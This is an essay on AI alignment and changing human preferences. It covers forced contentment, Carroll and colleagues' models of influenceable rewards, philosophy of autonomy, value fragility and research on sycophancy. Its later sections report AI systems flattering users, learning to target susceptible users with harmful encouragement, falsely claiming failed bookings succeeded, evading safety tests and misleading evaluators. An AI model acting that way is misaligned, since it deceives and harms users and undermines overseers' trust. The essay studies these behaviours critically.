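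How much she wanted the summit makes no difference to a machine that uses her later preferences. If being at the summit were worth 1,000 to her, and the drug made being on the sofa worth just as much, climbing would score 994 and the drug 999. The drug scores higher whenever its drawbacks are smaller than the climb's. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine, which makes everyone want only to lie quietly on the ground, applies this arithmetic to the whole population.

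Preference satisfaction therefore rules out forced contentment only if the machine can't get credit for satisfying preferences it has created. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* scores the assistant in each round by the human's private state in that round, which is safe as long as the assistant can't affect that state. *reward function learning the value function* considers a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its owner wants it to cook or to wash. Ideally its learning would be "uninfluenceable", meaning that nothing it did could change the answer. One way to guarantee this is to define the answer as what the owner wanted on the day she bought the robot, which is again the rule that uses initial preferences.

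### A model of preferences that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any scoring rule avoids the problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. It then adds *θ*, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition rule, *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), gives the probability that an action *a* will turn the state *s* and cognitive state *θ* into *s*′ and *θ*′. An action can therefore change both the world and how she judges it.

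One definition of influence compares how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the machine had done nothing. Under this definition, an objective gives the machine an incentive to influence the person if every plan that scores best on it makes their preferences develop differently than they would have without the machine's actions.

In the main example, a machine can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. A machine that scores each step by what Bob wants at that step has a total of zero after two steps and a positive total from the third onwards, so it converts him.

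Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

| Objective | Preferences it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with, applied to every step | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with, applied to every step | Can stop her changing her mind, or make her miserable |
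| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the machine | Won't help her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, and makes the machine less capable |
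| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Satisfying a person's initial preferences worked well in the summit case, but it can produce bad results elsewhere. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the machine starts, it will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one and would come to hate the life. A machine that serves the original Derek persuades him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though each step scores minus 10 by his new preferences.

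Designers also can't solve the problem just by choosing how far ahead the machine plans. If it plans only a short way ahead, it can't carry out slow manipulation, or the manipulation may not increase its reward in time. But it also ignores long-term harms, so it may show people clickbait that pleases them today and loses their trust later. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which the machine can make one permanent change to a person's preferences. They prove that, under real-time reward, planning far enough ahead makes influence worthwhile for the machine whenever the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than the machine could make her without it.

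Their own proposal, ParetoUD, calls a plan "unambiguously desirable" if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. From these plans, the machine picks one that it can't improve by some of those preferences without making it worse by others. Suppose the woman in the summit example would stay on her sofa if the machine did nothing. Inaction then scores 0 by her present preferences and 10 by the reversed ones. The drug scores −1 and 9, so it is worse than inaction by both. The climb scores 4 and −6, so it is better by her present preferences but worse by the reversed ones. The machine therefore can't help her climb, even though she wants to and nobody has drugged her, because somebody could drug her.

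These small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The mathematics also doesn't determine which failures matter. Suppose that, instead of conspiracy theories, the machine offers Bob help to stop drinking, and he hates the idea until he is sober. The numbers could be identical, yet many people would want the machine to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count when preferences change.

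They also acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about having one's preferences changed. The woman might want never to lose her love of mountains, which would be a strong reason against the drug even if it were free. But a more thorough drug could remove that wish too.

### Growth and sour grapes

Protecting people's present preferences would also prevent some of the best changes in their lives. Suppose a six-year-old boy dislikes reading lessons, which we can score as −5, and sees no benefit in them. As an adult, he will value being able to read at 50. The lessons then score −5 by his initial preferences and 45 (50 − 5) by his later ones. The drug also does badly by the initial preferences and well by the later ones, so anyone who approves of the lessons but rejects the drug must be relying on something besides the scores.

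One difference is that the boy, who already enjoys stories, learns that books are full of them, while the woman learns nothing about mountains or sofas from the drug. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a machine could handle cases like the boy's by aiming at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want with better information or more thought.

But people's values can also change when they haven't learned any new facts. Someone may practise an art until she comes to love it, adopt a new way of life, or drift away from old interests. In these cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, the new preferences are in no sense better informed than the old ones. A machine could give weight to a person's past, present and future selves, but somebody would have to set the weights.

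*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments should respond when those judgments change. It suggests that a system should follow a change that reflects well-formed preferences, but might ignore one that occurs because someone has stopped considering all the information. Applying this rule would require knowing why each person's judgments changed, and the paper says researchers still need methods for finding out.

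A machine may also be able to change what people want without anything like a drug. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Philosophers call preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they adjust to what is available. A machine that aimed to satisfy the woman's later preferences could close the path to the summit and wait for her to stop caring. It could then truthfully report that she had everything she wanted, without ever having touched her brain.

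The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people who have lived with deprivation may not want what they have never had a chance to get. This is a problem even for a machine that changes nobody's preferences. Suppose a woman's family kept her out of school, and she now says she has no use for education. A machine that satisfies her present preferences will leave her as she is, and one that satisfies her future preferences may do so most easily by keeping her expectations low. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at what people are able to do and be. That would reveal what she lacks, but it would also let a machine overrule her about her own life, which is the objection critics make to objective list theories.

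Not all adaptation is a loss. A climber who can no longer walk may come to love painting, and it would be cruel to insist that she keep longing for summits. The philosopher Donald Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009. Unlike the fox, who changes his opinion of the grapes, the climber can find a new interest and still think mountains are wonderful. Also, nobody caused her injury to make her easier to please. If the home-care machine had caused it for that reason, her love of painting might be just as real, but satisfying it should not count in the machine's favour.

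### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for any assistant that serves someone across her whole life. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a single score leaves out. The woman might want to reach the summit because her mother climbed it, and a machine could learn far more about what would count as helping her from that reason than from the number 10. They accept that scores are adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost.

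Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe how a machine could have a reason to influence people even if it served every request perfectly. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 9 an hour for choosing music and 5 an hour for helping with tax returns. If it adds up its reward across all requests, it has a reason to steer people away from their taxes. They suggest an assistant that ranks its options only within a given sequence of requests and has no preference between sequences. If we treat what the woman wants as part of the request, such an assistant would gain nothing by giving her the drug. But it would also have no reason to avoid making her lose interest in the summit as a side effect of something else it did, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build one at scale.

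They would replace preferences with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant accepts that it may be wrong about what a user wants. It helps her make difficult choices without pretending to know the answer, and it refuses to harm other people for her. It puts her values before her immediate requests and lets those values develop without manipulating them. Society would have to negotiate the details. One advantage is that people already judge nurses, teachers and friends in a similar way, and most would agree that a good nurse doesn't use drugs to take away a healthy patient's ambitions.

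However, the ideal allows values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, so it still needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. That standard might also shift over time. If machines gradually made people easier to please, later generations might accept assistants that earlier ones would have rejected.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also tries to replace bare preferences, with what it calls "thick models of value". Kanwal and Tran explain that these include norms, roles and obligations, and that the aim is to keep AI systems and institutions consistent with them. They object that the proposal describes the goal without saying how to train a system to reach it. Their own approach, which builds on the model of Carroll and colleagues, lets a machine pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing but limits how it may change her. It must meet five conditions:

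- It may not create much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- She must not regret the result, judging by the preferences she has at the end.
- It may not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It may not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

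The drug would pass several of these tests. The woman would be glad of it afterwards, and it wouldn't give her any false beliefs. If it also changed her goals and her idea of herself to match, it wouldn't create any inner conflict. The fifth condition gives the machine a reason to hesitate only if it is unsure what she wants. The remaining condition, the limit on influence, would rule out the drug if the limit were low enough. The drug moves the value she places on the summit from 10 to 0 and on the sofa from 0 to 10, a total of 20 if we add up how far each value moves, so a machine with a limit of 5 couldn't use it. The condition would also prevent the machine from making the same change slowly, because although Kanwal and Tran describe one part of it as a limit on speed, their formula caps how far she may be from her expected course at any time.

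A limit like this treats good and bad changes alike. It could stop a machine from teaching the boy to love books, or from helping an addict whose preferences would otherwise stay the same. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the comparison to suit the setting, so that a teaching machine might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no machine. They admit that comparing with no intervention isn't enough in cases such as addiction, and that designers still have to decide which changes are improvements. The comparison also gets harder the longer people live with such machines. If a machine had looked after someone since birth, nobody could say with much confidence what she would have wanted without it.

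## What is wrong with imposing happiness, and with making it uniform

People object to forced contentment both because it is imposed and because it is often uniform, either across people or from moment to moment. Either feature can occur without the other. A machine could force each person into a different, eventful and delightful life, and doing so would wrong those who had refused. Or a billion volunteers could each ask to relive the same perfect afternoon forever. Granting their request wouldn't obviously wrong anyone, so anyone who dislikes the result has to explain what is bad about it.

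### A person's own good

The classic argument against making people happy by force comes from Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He argued that adults usually know their own feelings and circumstances better than officials do, and that a society that lets people try different ways of living can find out which ones work. He also thought that people exercise their judgment by choosing, and that someone who lets others choose how he lives needs only an ape's ability to imitate.

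The practical reasons get weaker as machines improve. A machine that could read the brain of the woman in the home-care example might predict better than she could what would please her. But the choice would still not be hers, however well the machine made it.

Mill allowed exceptions. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. Mill also made exceptions for children and people who can't look after themselves and, more notoriously, for whole societies he considered immature. A superintelligent machine might easily put humanity in that last category.

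In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and to accept or change them in light of one's deeper values. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes is using this capacity. But a machine could satisfy this definition by rewriting her deeper values along with her desires. John Christman, another philosopher, therefore also requires that she be able to look at how she came by a desire without rejecting it, and that whatever produced the desire did not distort the judgment she uses to look. The desires the machine gave her fail this condition because it also rewrote her judgment.

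### Being glad afterwards

Suppose an AI alters a person without her consent, and she then thanks it. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank you" theory, which justifies treatment without consent partly on the grounds that the patient will be grateful once she recovers. Parents rely on similar reasoning when they make children go to the dentist.

Gratitude is good evidence only if the patient could have reacted differently. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to help or harm a patient. If 90 per cent of the people it helps and 30 per cent of the people it harms are glad afterwards, there is a 75 per cent chance that it helped a patient who is glad. If the treatment makes everyone glad, that chance is only 50 per cent. In 2009, Stefan Priebe and colleagues reported on people in England who had been admitted to hospital for psychiatric treatment against their will. A year later,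 about 40 per cent of those interviewed thought the admission had been justified, which shows that the hospitals had left their patients able to disagree.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a strong reason against thinking that her gladness itself makes the alteration right. He imagined two people of sound mind with opposed religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view against their wishes. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards. If later acceptance justified the process, it would justify converting both people and then converting them back.

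Her gladness does affect what others may do next. Restoring her old mind would be a second alteration against her will, and Mill's principle protects her as she is now, provided she is still competent. So an act can be wrong even if nobody is entitled to reverse its result. The usual remedies for a wrong, such as giving back what was taken, aren't available here, which is a reason to have safeguards in place before any alteration.

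### Three kinds of consent

Doctors sometimes change people's moods without their consent. Electroconvulsive therapy passes a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure, and it can relieve severe depression. In England and Wales, doctors may give it to a patient who can't make the decision if an independent doctor agrees that it is appropriate and the patient hasn't validly refused it in advance. Except in emergencies, they may not give it to a patient who can decide and refuses.

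The doctors act because illness has damaged the patient's ability to decide, and they are trying to restore it. The machine also runs current through a woman's brain to make her feel better, but it overrides someone who could already decide for herself. The law doesn't let doctors treat a competent pessimist against her will merely because she would be happier afterwards, and few people think it should.

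People can also agree in advance to an alteration that will affect their judgment. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease, whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. He was competent with the stimulator off, but so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home, while with it on he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors switched it off and asked him to choose, and he chose to have it on.

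His consent carries a lot of weight because he had experienced both states and was competent when he gave his answer. A person who signs up for permanent bliss knows only one of the two states, and she gives up her chance to reconsider. Mill thought society should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Permanent bliss is not slavery, and people make other irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney, without anyone thinking the choice invalid, but a kidney donor can still regret the decision. The woman could avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing to one year of bliss, then deciding with the current off whether to continue.

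In the remaining case, nobody imposes anything. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, argue that artificial pleasure differs from other global dangers because people wouldn't try to avoid it and might even promote it. To threaten a civilisation, they say, a "super-drug" would have to be easy to use and spread as knowledge, like instructions for adjusting an implant that people already have, so that police couldn't cut off the supply. Users would drift towards higher doses and recruit their friends, and the harm would appear only after the habit was common. In their strangest example, gut bacteria engineered to produce a euphoric drug escape and start a "happiness pandemic", which carriers willingly spread.

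They expect the damage to come from falling births, overdoses and self-neglect, which could contribute to a collapse. They think extinction is unlikely, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time. Variety also offers some protection, because people with many artificial pleasures to choose from would spend their time looking for new ones, much as people do now, and most would prefer that to pressing a single button.

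If every adult freely chose the button, Mill's principle would give a reason to stop only those whose choice harmed others. Mill thought the law should punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not a man simply for being drunk. The same reasoning applies to parents of small children, whose duties last for years.

Free choices can also add up to a result that hardly anyone would have chosen. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, one person would enter a pleasure machine alone, another would enter once one neighbour had, another once two had, and so on. Everybody ends up inside, although 99 of them would have stayed out if nobody else had gone in. Nobody forces the last person to enter, but she can no longer choose the life she would have preferred, outside the machine with her neighbours. Surveys by Weijers suggest that this pattern is realistic, since more people said they would enter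 a machine if their families and friends already had.

Turchin and Denkenberger favour a mild form of artificial pleasure, "good enough but not too good", which would leave people working and planning. They suggest that people should give it to themselves under the control of some paternalistic entity. That entity would be stopping people from making themselves happier, rather than forcing happiness on them. Mill would have objected to that as well, unless the entity stopped them only long enough to make sure they knew the risks.

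### What autonomy is worth to a hedonist

Hedonists reply that autonomy matters only through its effects on feeling. Coercion frightens people and makes them resentful, and it often fails because the people in charge misjudge what others enjoy. Running one's own life is also satisfying. A hedonist can therefore support strong rights against interference. But suppose the machine alters the woman overnight, painlessly and correctly, and neither she nor anyone else ever suspects. The hedonist says that if she wakes up happier, she has benefited and lost nothing. Most people will still feel that something is wrong, but the hedonist can say that they learned this reaction from real cases, in which people who claimed to force others to be happy were usually lying or mistaken.

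That explanation is plausible, but the hedonist's position would give a machine that judges actions by total pleasure a reason to act in secret. Suppose the alteration adds 3 units of pleasure a year for forty years, 120 in all, and warning the woman beforehand would cause her 5 units of fear. The total is then 115 if the machine warns her and 120 if it doesn't. The harms of coercion that the hedonist lists also shrink as the machine becomes more skilful, so the hedonist's objections to force are weakest against the machine that could use it on the largest scale.

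She can reply that designers should build machines that never force anyone, because a machine that allows itself exceptions will sometimes be wrong about what people enjoy. This is a good rule, and even someone who disagrees with her about everything else could accept it. But it doesn't explain what the woman loses if the machine is right about what she enjoys, and on a hedonist view she loses nothing.

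### One perfect moment for ever

Yudkowsky's best-known argument against uniform happiness applies even if no one is forced into it. In his 2009 post *Value is Fragile*, he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no boredom, which spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". This is a more extreme case than his aliens who feel boredom only weakly.

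Yudkowsky describes two other minds that each lack one value. The first, which recalls the joy pills, cares about pleasant feelings but not about what they refer to. The second, which recalls the unread proofs, cares about everything except experience, though he says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He thinks that losing one value ruins the whole outcome in each case.

A mind that only wants high scores needs much less novelty than people do, so it may not develop boredom, even though trying new things is useful. Suppose it has a million days ahead of it, and each new experience is worth a random amount between 0 and 10. If its favourite so far is worth *b*, and it has *N* days left, trying something new instead loses about *b* − 5 that day and adds an average of (10 − *b*)²/20 to each later day. It should keep experimenting only while *N*(10 − *b*)²/20 is greater than *b*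 − 5. With a million days, it should stop once it finds something worth about 9.99, which takes about 1,000 tries on average, and repeat that experience for the other 999,000 days. With a longer future, it would spend an even smaller share of its days exploring, because the number of tries grows only with the square root of the number of days. A mind with a trillion days would explore for about one day in a million.

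Human boredom makes people keep wanting novelty for its own sake, even when they already know what they like best. *Value is Fragile* treats this as a quirk of human evolution that other minds need not share.

None of this shows that the repeating mind is badly off, since by assumption it isn't bored and the millionth replay feels as good as the first. Advocates of hedonium would say that Yudkowsky is adding a tedium that nobody in the example feels. He can answer that he values variety itself, and that a future without it is worse even if nobody in that future notices. But he thinks the standard that makes such a future dull exists only in human brains, so he is addressing people who already share it.

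### Whether small errors ruin everything

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely, which is an odd way to get something slightly wrong. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. They make small errors all over the face, and the result still looks like a person. Machines that learn human values from large amounts of data may make similar errors.

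Her objection is strong against the idea that a machine would leave out boredom, but weaker against a machine that searches for extremes. A program that draws a typical face stays close to the photographs it was trained on, whereas one that looks for the highest-scoring face may produce something strange. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that image-recognition networks would classify with great confidence. Many of the images they found looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the networks classified them as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

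How much harm a small error in a machine's goal does also depends on the goal's mathematical form. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of resources between pleasure and variety, which people value equally, but it gives variety only 90 per cent of the weight it gives pleasure. If every unit allocated to the same good adds the same amount to the machine's score, the machine puts all 100 into pleasure, because a unit always adds more there than it would in variety. If returns diminish, so that the value of each good is the square root of the resources allocated to it, the machine puts about 55 units into pleasure and 45 into variety. By people's own standards, that is only about 0.1 per cent worse than an equal split.

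In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. The best argument he finds is that two goals can agree closely in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones. A very powerful optimiser searches far beyond the familiar ones, so the outcome that scores highest on a slightly wrong goal may be no better, by the right goal, than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith says that this argument is not conclusive, because somebody still has to show when and why the goals diverge.

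He also objects that the argument would prove too much. People's values differ, and some of his own friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If small differences in values ruin everything, a future shaped by these friends would be as worthless to Yudkowsky as one shaped by a paperclip maximiser would be to everyone else. Even hedonists might disagree slightly about perfect pleasure, and each group would regard the others' hedonium as worthless. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that a person could trust only her present self with the future, since reading a book might change her values.

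Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would, and that much of the worry comes from imagining that one agent takes control of everything and pushes its goal to the limit. Human societies have never needed everyone to share exactly the same values, because laws and rivals keep any one person from imposing theirs on everyone else. But he warns that dividing power is not enough by itself. He allows that a world shared between machines that want staples and machines that want drawing pins might be better than a world run by one of them, but he asks how much better.

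On balance, the objections show that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky's examples suggest, at least when goals have diminishing returns and no single agent is in charge. A machine with limited power and a slightly wrong idea of happiness might run a health service with some odd priorities. The looped experience becomes a serious possibility if the machine has no rivals and always prefers more of what it values most.

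### A billion copies

Happiness can also be uniform across people. The forum post *Utopic Nightmares* describes a hypothetical society that has perfected genes and upbringing, so that every child grows up in an arranged paradise and every adult is identical in body and mind. Hedonium could take this further, with a billion copies of one blissful mind, all in the same state.

In his 2006 paper *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If the universe is big enough, an exact copy of any experience probably occurs elsewhere in it. If copies didn't count separately, relieving someone's pain would never reduce the amount of pain in the universe, because the same pain would still exist elsewhere. Bostrom also argues that a computer running a mind on unreliable components, or with parts of the computation duplicated,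 could produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

If he is right, a billion identical minds contain a billion times as much pleasure as one, but someone could still hold that each further copy adds less value. If the first blissful mind is worth 10, and each copy is worth half as much as the one before, then a billion minds are worth just under 20 in total, and three different people whose lives are worth 8 each would be better.

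This kind of discount looks much less attractive when the copies are suffering. Few people would say that the billionth copy's agony hardly counts because others feel the same, so anyone who discounts only pleasure has to explain why suffering is different. The discount also requires a definition of a copy. If only perfect duplicates lose value, an optimiser can restore the full total by giving each mind a spot of a different colour in the corner of its vision. If the discount depends on how similar the minds are, somebody has to measure similarity, and most ordinary human lives might lose value too, because they are fairly similar.

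A person who prefers variety may do better to admit that the copies are no worse off for being copies. Her complaint is about the population as a whole, just as a library with a million copies of one novel is a poor library even if every reader enjoys the book. Variety is reasonable to care about, but her complaint is much weaker than the one the woman in the bed could have made, because none of the copies has anything to object to.

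### Three stories

Three well-known stories are useful test cases because fiction can separate features that would be hard to separate in life. The stories are not evidence that anything like them will happen, since their writers chose the outcomes.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows embryos in bottles, up to 96 identical twins from a single egg, and trains children in their sleep to like the work it has planned for them. Adults take a pleasant drug called soma. The state rarely has to overrule people's wishes because it shaped those wishes. Readers can therefore judge uniformity and manufactured approval mostly apart from open force. The main objection comes from John, who grew up outside the system and claims the right to be unhappy.

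Williamson's "With Folded Hands" depicts force without uniformity. The people in it remain different from one another, and most are miserable under the robots' protection. The robots operate on the brain of their inventor, who had been trying to shut them down. He wakes up cheerful and believes that he was wrong about them. A salesman who watches this happen quickly tells the robots that he is happy too, so that they won't operate on him.

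In Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), a human starship meets the Super Happy People, aliens who find any suffering unbearable and want to remove pain from human beings. They mean well, are honest about their plan, and offer to take on some human values in return, but they are too powerful to refuse. Their plan involves no malice, deception or mistake about what people feel, which leaves only the fact that humanity didn't choose it. The aliens carry out the change in one of the story's two endings, while in the other the crew prevents it by destroying an inhabited star system, killing billions of people.

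## Systems now trained on approval and wellbeing

Companies train language models partly to win people's approval. If the argument about forced contentment is broadly right, these models should already show early signs of the problem by finding ways to win approval without benefiting people.

### How ratings become the goal

The usual way to train a language model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

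Suppose a man asks whether to send his brother an angry letter. If 73 per cent of raters prefer "send it, you deserve to be heard" to "wait a day", the first answer will score about 1 point higher. The man may regret the letter next week, but nobody asks for his rating then, so his regret can't lower the score.

This method works well when people can judge an answer immediately, such as whether a program runs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it fails when people ask about relationships, habits and hard decisions, because what they want to hear often differs from what would help them. A company could ask the man about his letter a month later. But such ratings are slow and scarce, and it is hard to tell which of many conversations affected how someone's life went, so training relies on immediate ratings, which are plentiful. A company that earns more from heavier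 use also has little reason to teach a model to end a conversation.

Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". Anderson and colleagues define it as unjustified agreement or endorsement, so a system is sycophantic if it assures the man, without evidence, that his brother is in the wrong, but not if it only comforts him.

The best-known case involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the updated model had flattered people and had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of several changes in the update was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

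The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The episode shows that approval figures can look good while a model gets worse, and that a company can let those figures outweigh its own testers' doubts. It doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

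### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI stopped before anyone could see where further training would have led. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already explored this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had other language models play the users and rate the answers of a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. They then trained the small model on those ratings and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

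In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they felt tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, violence or theft, and approved if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them and even to tell them how to do it. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by questioning the weather in New York. It also learned to leave out the bad consequences when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and to agree with even the most extreme views when they asked about politics.

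All the simulated users in these tests rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. They found that the model learned to target the susceptible users even when they made up only 2 per cent of the total, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

A made-up example shows why training on approval would favour a model that encourages only susceptible users. Suppose sensible advice pleases 80 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of susceptible ones. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 78.8 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6 per cent. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest sensible advice gets 80.2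 per cent. A company watching the average would see a rise of 1.4 points over sensible advice for everyone, and might well take it as an improvement.

The experiment made targeting easier than usual because the background text for each susceptible user implied that he was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users seldom introduce themselves that way, although a long conversation history might reveal the same traits. Language models also produced the simulated ratings, and Williams and colleagues claim only that these are plausible for some minority of real people.

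The results on safeguards are more worrying. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

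Later and parallel work suggests that training can lead models to mislead people even without simulated users. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing human evaluators that its wrong answers were right. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained several models to sound warmer and found that they made more factual errors and agreed more readily with users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad. These models misled people without being asked to, but none did anything as extreme as Williams's chatbot therapist.

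### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 widely available models took the user's side. On about 3,000 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done far more often than human advisers did. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, puts the overall difference at 49 per cent. The Decoder describes a test case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's "intention to clean up" and blamed the park.

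Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of them. They could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault, so tossing a coin would have given about the same result. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence that the models favour the user. Companies have since replaced most of the models in the study, so the exact rates may be out of date.

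Two experiments tested how flattery from AI affects people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves on the wrong side of a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. Those told they were right were 28 per cent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour than those told they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those given a flattering chatbot ended up 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

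Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in the published version, and conclude that even one conversation can have this effect. The "dependence" in their title means a stated intention to come back, which is much weaker than being unable to stop. In the conversations about real conflicts, the comparison group's chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from scolding in that group rather than flattery in the other.

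Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks on topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

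The flattering chatbot made people feel better and more understood after each conversation. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The effect is small, since a random person from the flattering chatbot group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The flattering chatbot group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt about as well understood by them.

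Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot had become a more serious rival to friends and family. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, and flattery cut this gap to 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected that making a friend, relative or partner understand them would take more effort, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

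In another of the experiments, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

In a four-week trial reported in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied loneliness more directly. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less time with others. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer. Ruan, Teubner and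 Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point out that nobody in the trial went without a chatbot. The trial can therefore compare ways of using ChatGPT, but it can't show whether using it makes people lonelier.

### Training for wellbeing instead

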